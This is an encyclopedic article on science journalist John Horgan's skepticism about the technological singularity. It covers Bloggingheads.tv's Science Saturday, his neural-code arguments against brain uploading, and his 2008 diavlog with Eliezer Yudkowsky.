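# John Horgan's skepticism about the singularity on Bloggingheads.tv

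## John Horgan, Science Saturday and the singularity

The singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and changes the world in ways no one can forecast. John Horgan, an American science journalist, has long argued that belief in it is closer to religion than to science, and that believers badly underrate how hard it would be to build a human-level mind or copy a person's mind into a computer. He made this case in magazines and on Bloggingheads.tv, a website of recorded webcam conversations. He questioned Eliezer Yudkowsky there in 2008, an AI theorist who took seriously the prospect of machines smarter than people.

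That conversation is still of interest because the two men were arguing about a prediction, and some of the years it covered have now passed. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity." Two academics, Riemer and Peter (2026), replied in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* that he was wrong. Horgan has also continued to write about the subject. His list of columns in *About Cross-Check* includes "The Singularity Cult" from October 2025 and "What Is It Like to Be a Superintelligent Machine?" from February 2026.

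### Bloggingheads.tv and its Saturdays

Robert Wright, who writes books on evolution and religion, and Mickey Kaus, a political blogger, launched Bloggingheads.tv on November 1, 2005. The site also lists a third co-founder, Greg Dingle. The idea, Wright told The Brown Daily Herald, was that the internet "makes high-brow video economically feasible" (*Econ prof Loury takes on the blogosphere*, 2007). Two people talked by telephone while each faced a computer camera, then uploaded their recordings, which viewers saw side by side. The site called the result a "diavlog," from "dialog" and "vlog" (video blog). Links under the picture let viewers jump between topics. In October 2007, the New York Times website began carrying selected clips in its opinion section.

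Most of the early diavlogs were about politics. In 2007, Wright asked Horgan and George Johnson, a science writer for the Times, to try a science show. Horgan said on a Scientific American podcast, *The Encyclopedia of Life; and the End of John Horgan's Pessimism*, that by mid-May they had recorded about five segments, in which they "just talked for an hour about whatever is on our minds." The show became Science Saturday, the site's weekly science conversation, usually with Horgan, Johnson or both. Guests included the geneticist Craig Venter, the philosopher David Chalmers and Aubrey de Grey, a gerontologist who hopes to defeat aging. The science writer Carl Zimmer (2007), in *From blogger to blogginghead*, called the show "strangely addictive" and invited readers to send in requests before he recorded his first appearance with Horgan.

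Regular contributors tended to interview guests who were new to the site. So when Horgan was paired with a first-time guest who believed in the singularity, their conversation was somewhere between a profile and a cross-examination, with no script or moderator.

The last Science Saturday was posted on December 24, 2011. Horgan and Johnson continued with a monthly series, "Science Faction". In a July 2012 talk on Bloggingheads.tv, they asked whether physicists had really found the Higgs boson and what bright young minds would study with physics in crisis. Wright announced in 2022 that Bloggingheads was ending, but the site still operates. In January 2026, its front page featured a conversation between Wright and the podcast host Daniel Faggella about the fate of humankind in a world of increasingly powerful AI.

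### The creationism quarrel of 2009

Nobody at the site vetted guests the way a journal vets papers, and four well-known science contributors left in 2009 as a result. That summer, Science Saturday ran a talk between Ronald Numbers, a historian of creationism, and Paul Nelson, a creationist who believes the Earth is only thousands of years old. A few weeks later, on a weekday, the linguist John McWhorter talked to Michael Behe, a leading advocate of intelligent design, the doctrine that some features of living things are too complex to have evolved without a designer. McWhorter opened by telling Behe that his latest book was "absolutely shattering." The site removed the video at McWhorter's request, and Wright restored it four days later, according to Christianity Today.

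Sean Carroll, a cosmologist at Caltech, announced that he would not appear again. Zimmer, the astronomer Phil Plait and the biologist PZ Myers followed, for somewhat different reasons. Carroll wrote in Preposterous Universe's *Bye to Bloggingheads* (2009) that viewers who do not know a field have to trust that both speakers are worth hearing, and he did not think creationists were. Zimmer (2009), in *Bloggingheads and the Old Challenges of New Tools*, wanted a stricter standard, under which everyone in a science forum would rely on peer-reviewed research directly relevant to the subject. Plait complained in *Bloggingheads* that the site had called creationism science. His description is a stretch even for the talk that ran on Science Saturday, and it does not fit the Behe talk at all.

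The usual summary of the affair, that the creationists went unchallenged, also fits McWhorter's talk better than Numbers's. McWhorter offered little or no resistance. The Panda's Thumb's *Bloggingheads' business plan* (2009) supported the walkout but credited Numbers with "a pretty fair job" of defending science against Nelson, though Zimmer objected that nobody questioned the 6,000-year-old Earth.

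Wright answered in the comments at Preposterous Universe. He wrote that his staff had arranged both talks without his knowledge, and that he had told them more than a year earlier that Behe should appear only opposite a real expert in the relevant biology. He had since tightened the rules but would not promise to keep creationists off the site for good. In *Sean Carroll and Carl Zimmer quit Bloggingheads for promoting creationism* (2009), published on Why Evolution Is True, the biologist Jerry Coyne called on Horgan and Johnson by name to resign unless they got assurances, but both remained contributors.

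Yudkowsky, who had become a contributor himself, also stayed. In *Why I'm Staying On Bloggingheads.tv*, Yudkowsky (2009) granted that giving Behe a "non-opponent" was terrible but accepted it as an honest mistake. He argued that creationists already had plenty of airtime, so it made more sense to send a bright student to beat them than to refuse the debate. One reader asked whether the complaint didn't also apply to Yudkowsky's own diavlog with de Grey, which had no clashes even though de Grey's views were far from the scientific consensus. Yudkowsky replied that the site had asked him for an interview, not a debate, and that he had pressed de Grey on one or two points.

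That question bears more directly on the singularity than anything about Behe does. Zimmer's test, applied strictly, would probably have kept the singularity off Science Saturday, since there was very little peer-reviewed literature on it in 2008. Carroll's test would have admitted anyone whom informed people took seriously, but Horgan disputed whether informed people should take the singularity seriously. The editorial policy that the site posted after the quarrel did not settle the matter. In it, the site promised to choose guests for their "past contributions to public discourse" and disclaimed any endorsement of their views. An appearance on the show was therefore no evidence that an idea had been vetted, and any scrutiny the idea received came from the other speaker.

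Wright's rule for Behe called for an expert, and by that standard Horgan was an odd fit for that job. *About John Horgan*, on his website, concedes that his critics are right and that he has no scientific training. He had, however, spent twenty-five years listening to scientists make promises.

### A critic of large promises

Horgan's first writing job, from 1983 to 1986, was at *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine for electrical engineers, when AI was in fashion. Mind Matters' *Why Did a Prominent Science Writer Come To Doubt the AI Takeover?* quotes his later recollection of a special issue on how AI would transform the world. He edited one of its articles, by Frederick Hayes-Roth, a computer scientist who expected machines to soon replace doctors, lawyers, financial specialists and other professionals. Two decades later, machines had not replaced them.

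Horgan then spent eleven years as a staff writer at *Scientific American*, which fired him in 1997 in a dispute over his first book, *The End of Science* (1996). In it, he argued that scientists have already made the great discoveries in pure science, by which he meant the attempt to understand the universe and our place in it. He expected researchers to keep refining, extending and applying what they know, but to find nothing comparable to natural selection, the double helix, the Big Bang, relativity or quantum mechanics. The book became a bestseller, and most scientists who discussed it disagreed with it. The physicist Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate, objected that every answered question in science leads to a new kind of question, and coined the term "Horganism" for excessive pessimism about science.

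Horgan's doubts about the singularity do not follow from this thesis. He always allowed for progress in applied science, and in the 2007 podcast he mentioned better cancer treatments and technologies to ease the environmental crisis. A thinking machine might well be applied science too, requiring a great deal of engineering but no new law of nature, so someone could accept the argument of *The End of Science* and still expect such a machine by 2045.

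The missing premise comes from Horgan's second book, *The Undiscovered Mind: How the Human Brain Defies Replication, Medication and Explanation* (1999). The book criticizes the fields that claim to explain or treat the mind, from psychoanalysis and psychiatric drugs to evolutionary psychology and neuroscience. "Replication" in the subtitle refers to AI. If these fields have not explained how a brain produces a mind, then a forecast that engineers will soon reproduce one assumes knowledge nobody has. Horgan later made the argument more specific by focusing on the neural code, the largely unknown rules by which neural activity becomes perception, memory and thought.

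This is a serious reason to doubt that engineers can copy a brain, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they can match its abilities, since they might do that without relying much on neuroscience. Likewise, the record of broken promises justifies distrusting the next confident prediction of a date, but it is weak evidence that the singularity will never happen.

Horgan was not gloomy about everything, and his views could change. In 2007 he was planning a hopeful book on the end of war, although over 90 percent of the more than 200 students surveyed for one of his courses thought that war would never stop. Edge's *Science Saturday* (2008) preserves a topic list for the January 4, 2008 show that includes the entry "John softens his pessimism about neuroscience," though the list doesn't show how much he softened it. In *About Cross-Check*, Horgan describes himself as "especially hard on scientists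 touting flimsily supported big ideas," and by 2008 the singularity was one of the biggest ideas around.

### Three ideas under one word

Arguing against "the singularity" was difficult, though, because people were using the word for at least three separate ideas. In a September 2007 post for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI (2007), Yudkowsky called them accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. LessWrong, the discussion site he founded, links them respectively with Ray Kurzweil, Vernor Vinge and I. J. Good.

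Kurzweil, an inventor and author, reasons from trends. He argues that technology helps to build better technology, so change keeps speeding up and the coming decades will bring more of it than people expect. Computing power has doubled at fairly regular intervals, and he extends that curve to date his predictions. He has repeatedly given 2029 as the date for a machine that can do everything a human can. For 2045 he predicts, in words quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), that "we will multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with our machines. A billionfold increase is about thirty doublings, so the forecast depends on the doublings continuing and on more computing power bringing more intelligence. A reader of *The Undiscovered Mind* would question the second assumption. In 2010 Kurzweil scored his own past predictions at 86 percent correct; some independent estimates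 were much lower.

The name comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, often by going to infinity. For example, the function 1/(T − t) goes to infinity as time t approaches T. An exponential curve has a finite value at every date, however steep it becomes, so the word, taken literally, is a rather poor fit for Kurzweil's steady doublings.

Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used "singularity" to mean a limit on prediction. Yudkowsky labelled this view *event horizon*, after the physicists' term for the boundary of a black hole, beyond which an outside observer can see nothing. On this view, once minds greater than ours are making the decisions, we cannot work out what they will do, because we would have to be as clever as they are to predict them reliably. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a symposium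 that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge expected the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years" and the end of the human era shortly after. His view is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's, because if Vinge is right, nobody can give a detailed account of life after 2045.

Good's idea depends least on trends. In a 1965 paper, the British statistician imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that outdoes any human at every intellectual task. Because designing machines is an intellectual task, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* later took its starting point from this paper. The argument doesn't require steady progress or a predicted date, and the process could begin after decades of stagnation. It does require each round of improvement to yield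 enough to drive the next, and Good's critics and defenders have mostly debated whether it would.

A person can hold one of these views and reject the other two. For example, evidence that chips had stopped getting faster would badly weaken Kurzweil's forecast but barely affect Good's argument.

### Machine minds, copied minds and the hope of a good outcome

Discussions of the singularity often included claims about strong AI and superintelligence. Strong AI is a machine with human-level general intelligence. Some writers also require it to be conscious, which makes claims of strong AI much harder to test, because a machine might do everything a person can without its makers knowing whether it felt anything. Scientific American defines superintelligence as "a system that exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive domains."

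Brain uploading means copying a particular person's mind into a computer. Someone would have to record the brain's structure in enough detail, turn the record into a working model and run it. Strong AI could arrive without any of this, on a design that looks nothing like a brain, and uploading might still never become possible. A successful upload, however, would itself be a machine with human-level intelligence, and its makers might not need a general theory of how intelligence works. They would still need to know which details of the neurons mattered, so ignorance of the brain is a much more direct objection to uploading than to strong AI. Even a perfect copy would leave open whether the original person had survived or only been copied.

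Kurzweil predicts that humans will merge with machines and share in the powers of a greater intelligence, which encourages people to treat a good outcome as part of the singularity. Good's argument concerns only the machine's ability and has no premise about its goals. Vinge did not take human survival for granted, and in 1993 he asked whether events could "be guided so that we may survive." Yudkowsky's chief concern was the danger. People still disagree about the outcome. An essay from the Social Science Research Council (SSRC) contrasts optimists, who expect a utopia of abundance, with "doomers," who expect disaster, although both camps foresee the same superhuman machines.

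Horgan recalled years later, in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that his 2008 interview with Yudkowsky "didn't go well" because he had mistaken him for a disciple of Kurzweil.

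## Horgan's written case against the singularity, 2008 to 2010

Horgan set out his fullest case in June 2008 in *The Singularity*, a special report by *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine where he had started his career. In his introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, Glenn Zorpette wrote that most of the contributors had never publicly embraced or rejected the singularity. He picked Horgan, the author of *The Undiscovered Mind*, to write about consciousness.

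In *The Consciousness Conundrum*, Horgan (2008) began by admitting that he would love to believe in the singularity. He was 54, with a bad knee and a poor memory, and its proponents were promising brain chips that would sharpen his mind and, later, an endless life as software. But most of these proponents were computer specialists, and neuroscientists thought the promise naive. Eric Kandel, a neuroscientist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on memory in sea slugs, said that "no one has the foggiest notion" how a brain makes a conscious mind.

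### The neural code argument

Theodore Berger, a biomedical engineer, had suggested that chips might one day load expertise directly into people's brains. To build such a chip, engineers would have to know which pattern of neural activity corresponds to knowing a skill such as French. To upload a whole mind, they would have to find and transfer every such pattern. Horgan concluded that both projects need the neural code, which nobody has.

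Researchers had candidates for the neural code, and Horgan went through them again in Scientific American's *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, a revised version of the essay written when he was 62. In the 1930s the British neurobiologist Edgar Adrian showed that a sensory neuron fires faster as the stimulus gets stronger. In a rate code like this, only the number of electrical pulses, or spikes, matters, while in a temporal code their timing matters too. Horgan's example is a pair of sequences, 010101 and 100011, in which each 1 is a spike. Both contain three spikes, so they mean the same thing in a rate code but can mean different things in a temporal one. Six time slots allow only seven counts but 64 patterns, so a temporal code can carry far more information.

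Other researchers looked for the code in the joint firing of many neurons. Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed in 1990 that neurons firing together 40 times a second play a key role in consciousness. Koch later helped revive a different idea, that single neurons can represent particular people. He and the neurosurgeon Itzhak Fried had found neurons in epilepsy patients that responded to pictures of Bill Clinton or Sylvester Stallone.

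There may also be no single code to find. Gerald Edelman, another Nobel laureate, told Horgan that every brain is unique and keeps changing with experience, so the same input never produces the same set of signals twice. Koch suspected that brains go on "inventing new codes as necessary." If they are right, engineers would have to work out a separate code for each person and keep revising it.

A blogger replied within days, in Thinking as Hobby's *IEEE on The Singularity* (2008), that the brain must follow regular principles whether or not it follows a universal one. Horgan had reported that temporal codes might predominate in areas responsible for higher functions such as decision-making, but the blogger pointed out that barn owls use spike timing for something much more basic, locating a sound from the tiny delay between their ears. So scientists had already deciphered a little of the neural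 code, at least in simple circuits.

The changeability of the brain that Koch pointed to makes it harder to read out a mind, but it may help with modest bionic enhancement. The evidence for it came from neural prostheses, devices that replace lost functions of the nervous system. A brain that learns to use a device's signals does some of the decoding itself, which makes the engineers' job easier. By 2009, surgeons had fitted more than 100,000 people with artificial cochleas, even though nobody had deciphered the neural code. But loading expertise is much harder than restoring hearing. Andrew Schwartz, who had taught monkeys to control robotic arms through brain implants, said that nobody knew how the brain encodes memories.

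Horgan had been more hopeful a few months earlier. In *Changing My Mind About the Mind-Body Problem*, written for Edge's annual question in 2008, Horgan (2008) said he was "cautiously optimistic" that scientists would crack the neural code "within the next few decades." Better scanners and electrodes had changed his mind. This is probably the softened pessimism on the January topic list from Science Saturday. The two pieces don't contradict each other, because a problem that is unsolved now can be solved in thirty years. But a few decades from 2008 is roughly Kurzweil's 2045, so Horgan's timetable allowed for the main prerequisite of uploading to arrive about when Kurzweil needed it.

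### What a count of operations leaves out

Believers who expected computers to overtake the brain soon had a simple calculation, which Horgan reproduced. Take the number of synapses, the junctions across which neurons signal to one another, and multiply it by the average number of spikes each one handles per second:

10¹⁵ synapses × 10 spikes per second = 10¹⁶ operations per second

The estimate of ten quadrillion operations per second depends on two uncertain numbers, the brain's synapse count and its firing rate. Horgan gave the brain about 100 billion neurons, each linked to as many as 100,000 others, and got "quadrillions" of connections, but this treats the maximum as typical. In the same issue, the neuroscientists Koch and Tononi (2008), in *Can Machines Be Conscious?*, put the total at a couple of hundred trillion synapses, or about 2,000 per neuron. Their figure lowers the estimate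 to two quadrillion operations per second. Horgan also reported that firing rates vary, from one or two spikes per second in some areas involved in higher functions to 100 or more in sensory and motor neurons.

IBM's Blue Gene/P supercomputer could reach three quadrillion operations per second with all 884,736 processors, though no customer had yet ordered one that big. By the lower estimate, IBM was already offering a machine with more raw power than a human brain, but nobody thought it had a mind. Horgan never disputed the hardware trend. He agreed that supercomputers would probably pass ten quadrillion operations per second within a decade, and in the revised essay he noted that some had.

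The calculation treats each spike at a synapse as one operation. The British neurobiologist Steven Rose doubted this and suspected that the brain also processes information through genes, hormones and other chemistry, which might make its true capacity many orders of magnitude higher. The calculation also leaves out the brain's software. It estimates how many operations a brain performs per second but not what they do, and a computer could perform ten quadrillion operations per second just by adding random numbers.

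How much the missing chemistry matters depends on the goal. Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts for the funder Open Philanthropy, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second, a tenth of the number in Horgan's essay, are enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. But his estimate was about performance, and preserving a particular person might require reproducing chemistry that a capable machine could do without.

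### Copying a brain without decoding it

The economist Robin Hanson, another contributor to the issue, denied that engineers need the code. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he proposed to "put aside the attempt to understand the mind" and copy the brain instead. This would require a scan showing every part of every neuron, and a model of how each type of part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones.

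Years later, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson explained the idea to Horgan with an analogy from computing. A programmer can write an emulator that makes a new computer act like an old one. The old programs will then run on it, even if the programmer doesn't know how they work.

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom developed the same idea in a 2008 roadmap for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They distinguished knowing how a piece of the brain responds to signals from knowing why it is organized that way, and argued that an emulation needs mostly the first kind of knowledge. They conceded that engineers would need some functional understanding, at least to tell which data matter and whether the emulation is working.

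This answers much of Horgan's argument. The uniqueness of every brain is a problem for someone compiling a general dictionary, but not for someone copying one brain. It also answers a thought experiment in the revised essay, in which Rose imagines a "cerebroscope" that records everything in his brain as he watches a red bus approach. He argues that scientists still could not tell what he was feeling, because his response depends on his whole history, including a bus that nearly ran him over as a child. But someone copying the brain does not have to interpret the recording. If the accident changed the brain's physical structure, a good enough copy would include that change. A blogger at Econlib (2008) objected to Hanson that an emulator that had never lived in his body could not direct it to catch a baseball. This objection fails for the same reason, provided the engineers scan the brain after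 its owner has learned to catch.

The main difficulty is copying a brain accurately enough. Koch and Tononi pointed to the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 nerve cells. Scientists had mapped its roughly 6,000 chemical synapses by 1986, but more than two decades later they still had no working model of its nervous system. A human brain has hundreds of millions of times as many cells, and its connections constantly change in strength. Hanson knew that modeling the parts might take longest, but he thought the details would "accrue in time" because researchers had already modeled some types of parts with modest effort. The lack of a working model of the worm's nervous system suggests that he was too optimistic.

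So Horgan probably overstated what people would need to learn before they could upload a mind. They would need accurate rules for how each part of a neuron behaves, but not a translation of spikes into thoughts. In 2008 they had neither the rules nor the translation.

### Machines that are not copies

The neural code argument applies to AI only if engineers must base their designs on the brain. Many believers did expect to do this. In the plan Horgan was attacking, scientists would reverse-engineer the brain's software and use what they learned to make computers smarter. His argument works against that plan, but he needed another one against AI in general, and in the essay he offered mostly the field's record. Marvin Minsky and Herbert Simon had predicted machines smarter than people within a generation, and half a century later Minsky admitted that computers could not tell cats from dogs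 without painstaking programming. Programmers overcame that limitation within a few years by training neural networks on labeled photographs.

Koch and Tononi shared Horgan's doubts about uploading and did not expect brain simulations to show anyone how to build a conscious machine in the next few decades. They still thought people would build one eventually, because they believed consciousness depends only on natural laws. They listed language, emotion, long-term memory and contact with the outside world among the things it does not seem to require. In their view, it requires a system that can be in a huge number of different states and that works as a single whole. A million light sensors in a camera do not qualify, because no sensor affects any other.

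They preferred to start from a simplified, mammal-like design and evolve it. Tomaso Poggio's work at MIT was one promising example. His layered networks of neuron-like elements learned to categorize images about as well as the best vision programs. The networks were still fragile, and did worse when researchers took them from cloudy New England to sunny California, but Poggio had not needed the neural code to build them.

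Horgan also blurred the two goals when he reported the believers' dates. He described a merger of humans and machines ending in "immortal software-based humans", Kurzweil's phrase, and wrote that this would happen by 2030 "according to Vinge." In the same special report, Vinge stood by his 2030 date, but for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. He listed five ways this might happen: AI, computer interfaces that amplify human thinking, biomedical improvement of the brain, the internet and its users acting as one superhuman being, and a vast network of embedded processors. None of the five requires uploading a mind.

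### The rapture and the real problems

At the end of the essay, Horgan called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision." He borrowed the science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod's phrase "the rapture for nerds", which alludes to the belief that Jesus will carry the faithful to heaven and leave sinners behind. *The Singularity* (2008), a post on Andrew Sullivan's blog The Dish, quoted this passage as Horgan's "bottom line" but included none of the essay's neuroscience.

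The comparison has some merit. Zorpette noticed that believers tended to predict their marvels within a period "so conveniently short" that they might live to benefit, and Kurzweil was following an anti-aging regimen so that he would live that long. People who hope to escape death have a motive for predicting an earlier date, which is a good reason to check their dates carefully. But that motive doesn't show that the dates are wrong, and it has very little bearing on forecasters who don't expect to be saved. Hanson, for one, predicted billions of tiny robots living in a single skyscraper, and warned that wages might fall so low that most people could not live on their earnings.

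Horgan also told scientists and engineers to address terrorism, nuclear proliferation, overpopulation, poverty, famine, environmental degradation, climate change, resource depletion and AIDS instead of "indulging in escapist, pseudoscientific fantasies." He did not estimate how many people or how much money the singularity was taking away from these problems. Much of the research he had just described also had other uses, such as treating deafness, blindness and paralysis. Thinking as a Hobby called it insulting to suggest that trying to understand the brain and build thinking machines was a distraction.

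The complaint also assumes that Horgan is right in the main argument. Preparing for machines that can do most human work is a poor use of talent if they are impossible or centuries away. But if they are likely within decades, they would affect nearly everything on his list, and it would be odd to call work on them escapism.

### Kurzweil as the target

*Science Cult* (Horgan, 2009) appeared in *Newsweek* in May 2009. Horgan repeated the neural code argument, but he now criticized mainly Kurzweil and wrote much more about the results of medical research. Artificial retinas had mostly let blind volunteers see only spots of light. Researchers had run hundreds of gene therapy trials without an unqualified success. The United States had spent more than $70 billion on cancer research since 1971, yet death rates rose until the early 1990s and then fell only slightly, largely because fewer men smoked.

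This evidence counted against Kurzweil's promise that medicine would keep people alive until they could upload themselves, but it had no bearing on whether anyone could build an intelligent machine. Horgan granted that programs could translate languages, recognize speech and play championship chess, but said they were still nowhere near the machines of science fiction. He also dropped the list of neglected problems and went from comparing the singularity to the rapture to calling it "an apocalyptic cult masquerading as science."

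By June 2010 Horgan was questioning Kurzweil's honesty. In *Singularity Schtick*, a Scientific American blog post about an admiring New York Times article, he recalled debating Kurzweil at the 2008 Singularity Summit, which he called "a revival meeting for the faithful". Kurzweil had seemed all too sincere there, but Horgan now wondered whether he was only promoting his books, courses and health supplements. Like the accusation that Kurzweil led a cult, this does not show that the forecast is false. Horgan had a stronger argument against the Times's list of famous admirers. He wrote that he also knew smart, accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, and that their faith did not make resurrection or reincarnation more credible.

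In the post, Horgan disputed Kurzweil's claim that the brain is far simpler than it looks because its design is in the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes. Horgan answered that geneticists and neuroscientists kept finding new layers of complexity, and that ten years after the first draft of the human genome, medicine had gained little from it. He did not mention the neural code. His answer is a fair warning that a short genome can still be very hard to understand, but his own figures supported a more direct one. With a quadrillion synapses and 50 million bytes, each byte would have to specify 20 million connections, so the genome cannot contain a finished adult brain. At most it contains instructions for growing a brain that then learns from experience. This should encourage anyone who wants to build a machine that learns, though it does not help anyone who wants to upload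 a particular adult.

Carl Zimmer, Horgan's former partner on Science Saturday, called "Science Cult" devastating, but went to see the believers for himself. *Can You Live Forever?* describes the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York and his later visits and calls to scientists. Zimmer made Horgan's point about hardware with a better example, in which faster machines produced far more data but understanding did not keep up. Researchers had sequenced the genomes of 4,087 flu viruses, at a rate that was rising almost exponentially, yet when swine flu reached New York that year, people could only wash their hands and wait for a vaccine.

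The summit was less like a revival meeting than Horgan's description suggests. Sandberg told the audience that a complete simulation of a brain would probably produce a mind, but that he had no evidence for this and wanted to test it. None of the researchers Zimmer consulted afterward took Kurzweil's vision seriously. Olaf Sporns, a neuroscientist who had built a computer model of the brain's large-scale network, said of uploading, "This is not going to happen." But he expected experiments with such models to reveal laws for building thinking networks, and he thought machines with humanlike cognition were only a matter of time. The psychologist Gary Marcus scoffed at a speaker who promised humanlike AI within ten years, but he also told Zimmer that "there are going to be machines that are cleverer than we are" and that people should start planning for them.

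## The 2008 conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky and other video exchanges

When Horgan interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky in June 2008, Yudkowsky was 28, had never attended college, and worked as a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit he had co-founded that later became MIRI. He was already trying to work out how to build "Friendly AI", a machine smarter than people whose goals would be good for them. *October 28, 2009 Episode* (2009), a podcast interview, covered his estimate of the odds of success and his reasons for thinking that it might be "monumentally dangerous" to produce AI with evolutionary software. Koch and Tononi had recommended evolving a machine from a simplified, mammal-like design. Yudkowsky worried that a designer who uses such methods and keeps whatever performs best may not know what goals he is selecting.

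Most of Yudkowsky's readers knew him from Overcoming Bias, a blog about human reasoning that he shared with Robin Hanson. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, has 33 of his posts from May 2008, with at least one on every day but one. Most were about quantum mechanics. In several he argued that the ordinary rules of science are too slow, and that a careful reasoner can sometimes settle a question before anyone has an experiment to test it. His main example was the many-worlds interpretation, which holds that every possible outcome of a quantum measurement happens, each in its own branch of reality. This was a promising subject for Horgan, who thought the singularity unscientific, because Yudkowsky openly disputed that scientists' usual standards were right.

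### What survives of the conversation

Yudkowsky announced the conversation on Saturday, June 7, 2008, in a post titled "Bloggingheads: Yudkowsky and Horgan", which drew 37 comments. The Bloggingheads.tv pages for two other Science Saturday episodes, from May 2008 and November 2010, give recording dates one day before the posting dates. If this episode followed the same schedule, Horgan and Yudkowsky talked on June 6.

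No transcript of the conversation has turned up. Volunteers transcribed two of Yudkowsky's later diavlogs, with Scott Aaronson and Massimo Pigliucci, and MIRI's *New Transcript* links to both. Apart from the recording, the evidence for what Horgan and Yudkowsky said is a remark Horgan made eight years later and comments from a few viewers, which are not enough to reconstruct who made which argument.

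### The wrong opponent

Horgan's remark comes from the introduction to his 2016 written interview with Yudkowsky for Scientific American. He explained that the 2008 conversation went badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil, and added that Yudkowsky "is no one's follower." The account is credible because Horgan was blaming himself, but he did not say which questions had failed.

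The assumption was easy to make. Horgan's essay for *IEEE Spectrum*, published the same month, was largely about Kurzweil's program. Yudkowsky's employer had "Singularity" in its name and ran the Singularity Summits, where Kurzweil was a leading speaker. On June 18, Horgan and his editor Glenn Zorpette discussed brain uploading on the Scientific American podcast *One Singular Sensation*. Its producers described the singularity as a point where computers "will allegedly attain consciousness and superintelligence." Yudkowsky's argument, however, did not require a conscious machine or an uploaded brain.

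Some reading beforehand would have corrected the mistake. Yudkowsky had published his post separating three meanings of "singularity" nine months earlier. *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, a 2002 mailing-list post apparently by Yudkowsky, argued that Kurzweil offered a "safe, sanitized, easily digestible view" and could not see that people might influence how the singularity turned out. This disagreement was fundamental for Yudkowsky, who had co-founded an institute to influence that outcome.

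In 2016 Horgan asked Yudkowsky how his views differed from Kurzweil's, and the answer shows that questions meant for one would have suited the other badly. Yudkowsky did not think anyone could use Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to predict when AI would arrive, because "AI is a software problem." He thought the first superhuman intelligence was unlikely to come from merging humans with machines. He also expected neuroscience to contribute as little to the first strong AIs as the look of birds did to the first airplanes.

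If Horgan had put his essay's arguments to Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky could have granted most of what Horgan wrote about the neural code and the brain's missing software without changing his views on AI. Horgan's suspicion of happy endings would not have applied to him either, because Yudkowsky thought it was false to tell people that they were on course for wonderful times. An hour of such questions would have taught viewers much more about Kurzweil than about Yudkowsky.

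Horgan could have asked Yudkowsky harder questions, such as why each round of self-improvement should yield enough to drive the next, how researchers could test a theory of safe superintelligence before one existed, and what Yudkowsky's small institute had accomplished in its first eight years. None of these questions requires expertise in neuroscience, and Horgan had been asking scientists questions like the last one for most of his career. Perhaps he did ask some of them, but if he misunderstood Yudkowsky's position, he had little reason to concentrate on its weakest points.

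### The viewer who scored it for Horgan

At least one part of Horgan's written case came up in the diavlog, since a viewer who commented on the exchange took issue with it. The viewer called Horgan "a sloppy thinker" but judged that, if the two men had been competing over the credibility of AI research, Horgan had won. The viewer warned that if Yudkowsky cared about persuading people outside the field before the singularity, he needed an answer to the charge that it was just an apocalyptic religion. Yudkowsky would hear that charge again, the viewer said, and it was devastating in a "somewhat illogical way".

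The comparison with religion is illogical, since a belief can resemble a religion and still be true. But it is effective because someone who knows nothing about AI can grasp it at once, while the reply takes much longer. Horgan's mistake about Kurzweil also weakens it less than it weakens the neural code argument. Yudkowsky wasn't promising viewers eternal life as software, but he was warning of a possible catastrophe that a few people who understood the danger might avert, which also sounds like an apocalyptic sect. An engineer warning about a weak dam would sound the same. A viewer could tell the two apart only by examining the reasons for the warning, and the comparison with religion discourages people from doing that.

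Another viewer had nearly the opposite experience. While listening to this diavlog and Yudkowsky's next one, the viewer kept remembering Overcoming Bias posts that answered or challenged almost every claim. The two reactions are compatible, because a brief reply from Yudkowsky could remind a regular reader of the blog of several thousand words of argument, while most people who came from Bloggingheads had only the reply.

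Comments like these show how an argument struck individual viewers, but not who won. The commenters had chosen to watch and felt strongly enough to write, and many already read one of the two speakers. Nobody asked a sample of viewers what they thought before and after. The verdict for Horgan deserves more attention than praise for Yudkowsky would, because the person who gave it didn't admire Horgan's thinking, but it is still one person's guess about what other people found credible.

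As predicted, Yudkowsky heard the charge again five months later, from his next opponent on the site. In 2009, during the quarrel over creationists, a reader of Aaronson's blog recalled that Horgan had "basically called them a technology cult" and wondered why the singularity's presence on Bloggingheads had not led to similar objections.

### Horgan's other conversations

Horgan also discussed the future of the mind with his regular partner, George Johnson. The topic list for their January 4, 2008 talk, preserved by Edge, includes Horgan's answer to that year's Edge question, so viewers had apparently heard about his new optimism on the neural code five months before he questioned Yudkowsky. The list also included "The trouble with relying on experts", which later proved to be a problem with the singularity too, because most of the experts on it believed in it.

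A year later Horgan and Johnson discussed the next Edge question, "What will change everything?" A few lines of that conversation survive on Edge. In these, Horgan describes the people who answer the annual question as mostly scientists, with some "quasi-scientist pundits", but he and Johnson do not discuss any particular answer. The question invited predictions about thinking machines, but it is unclear whether they spent much time on any.

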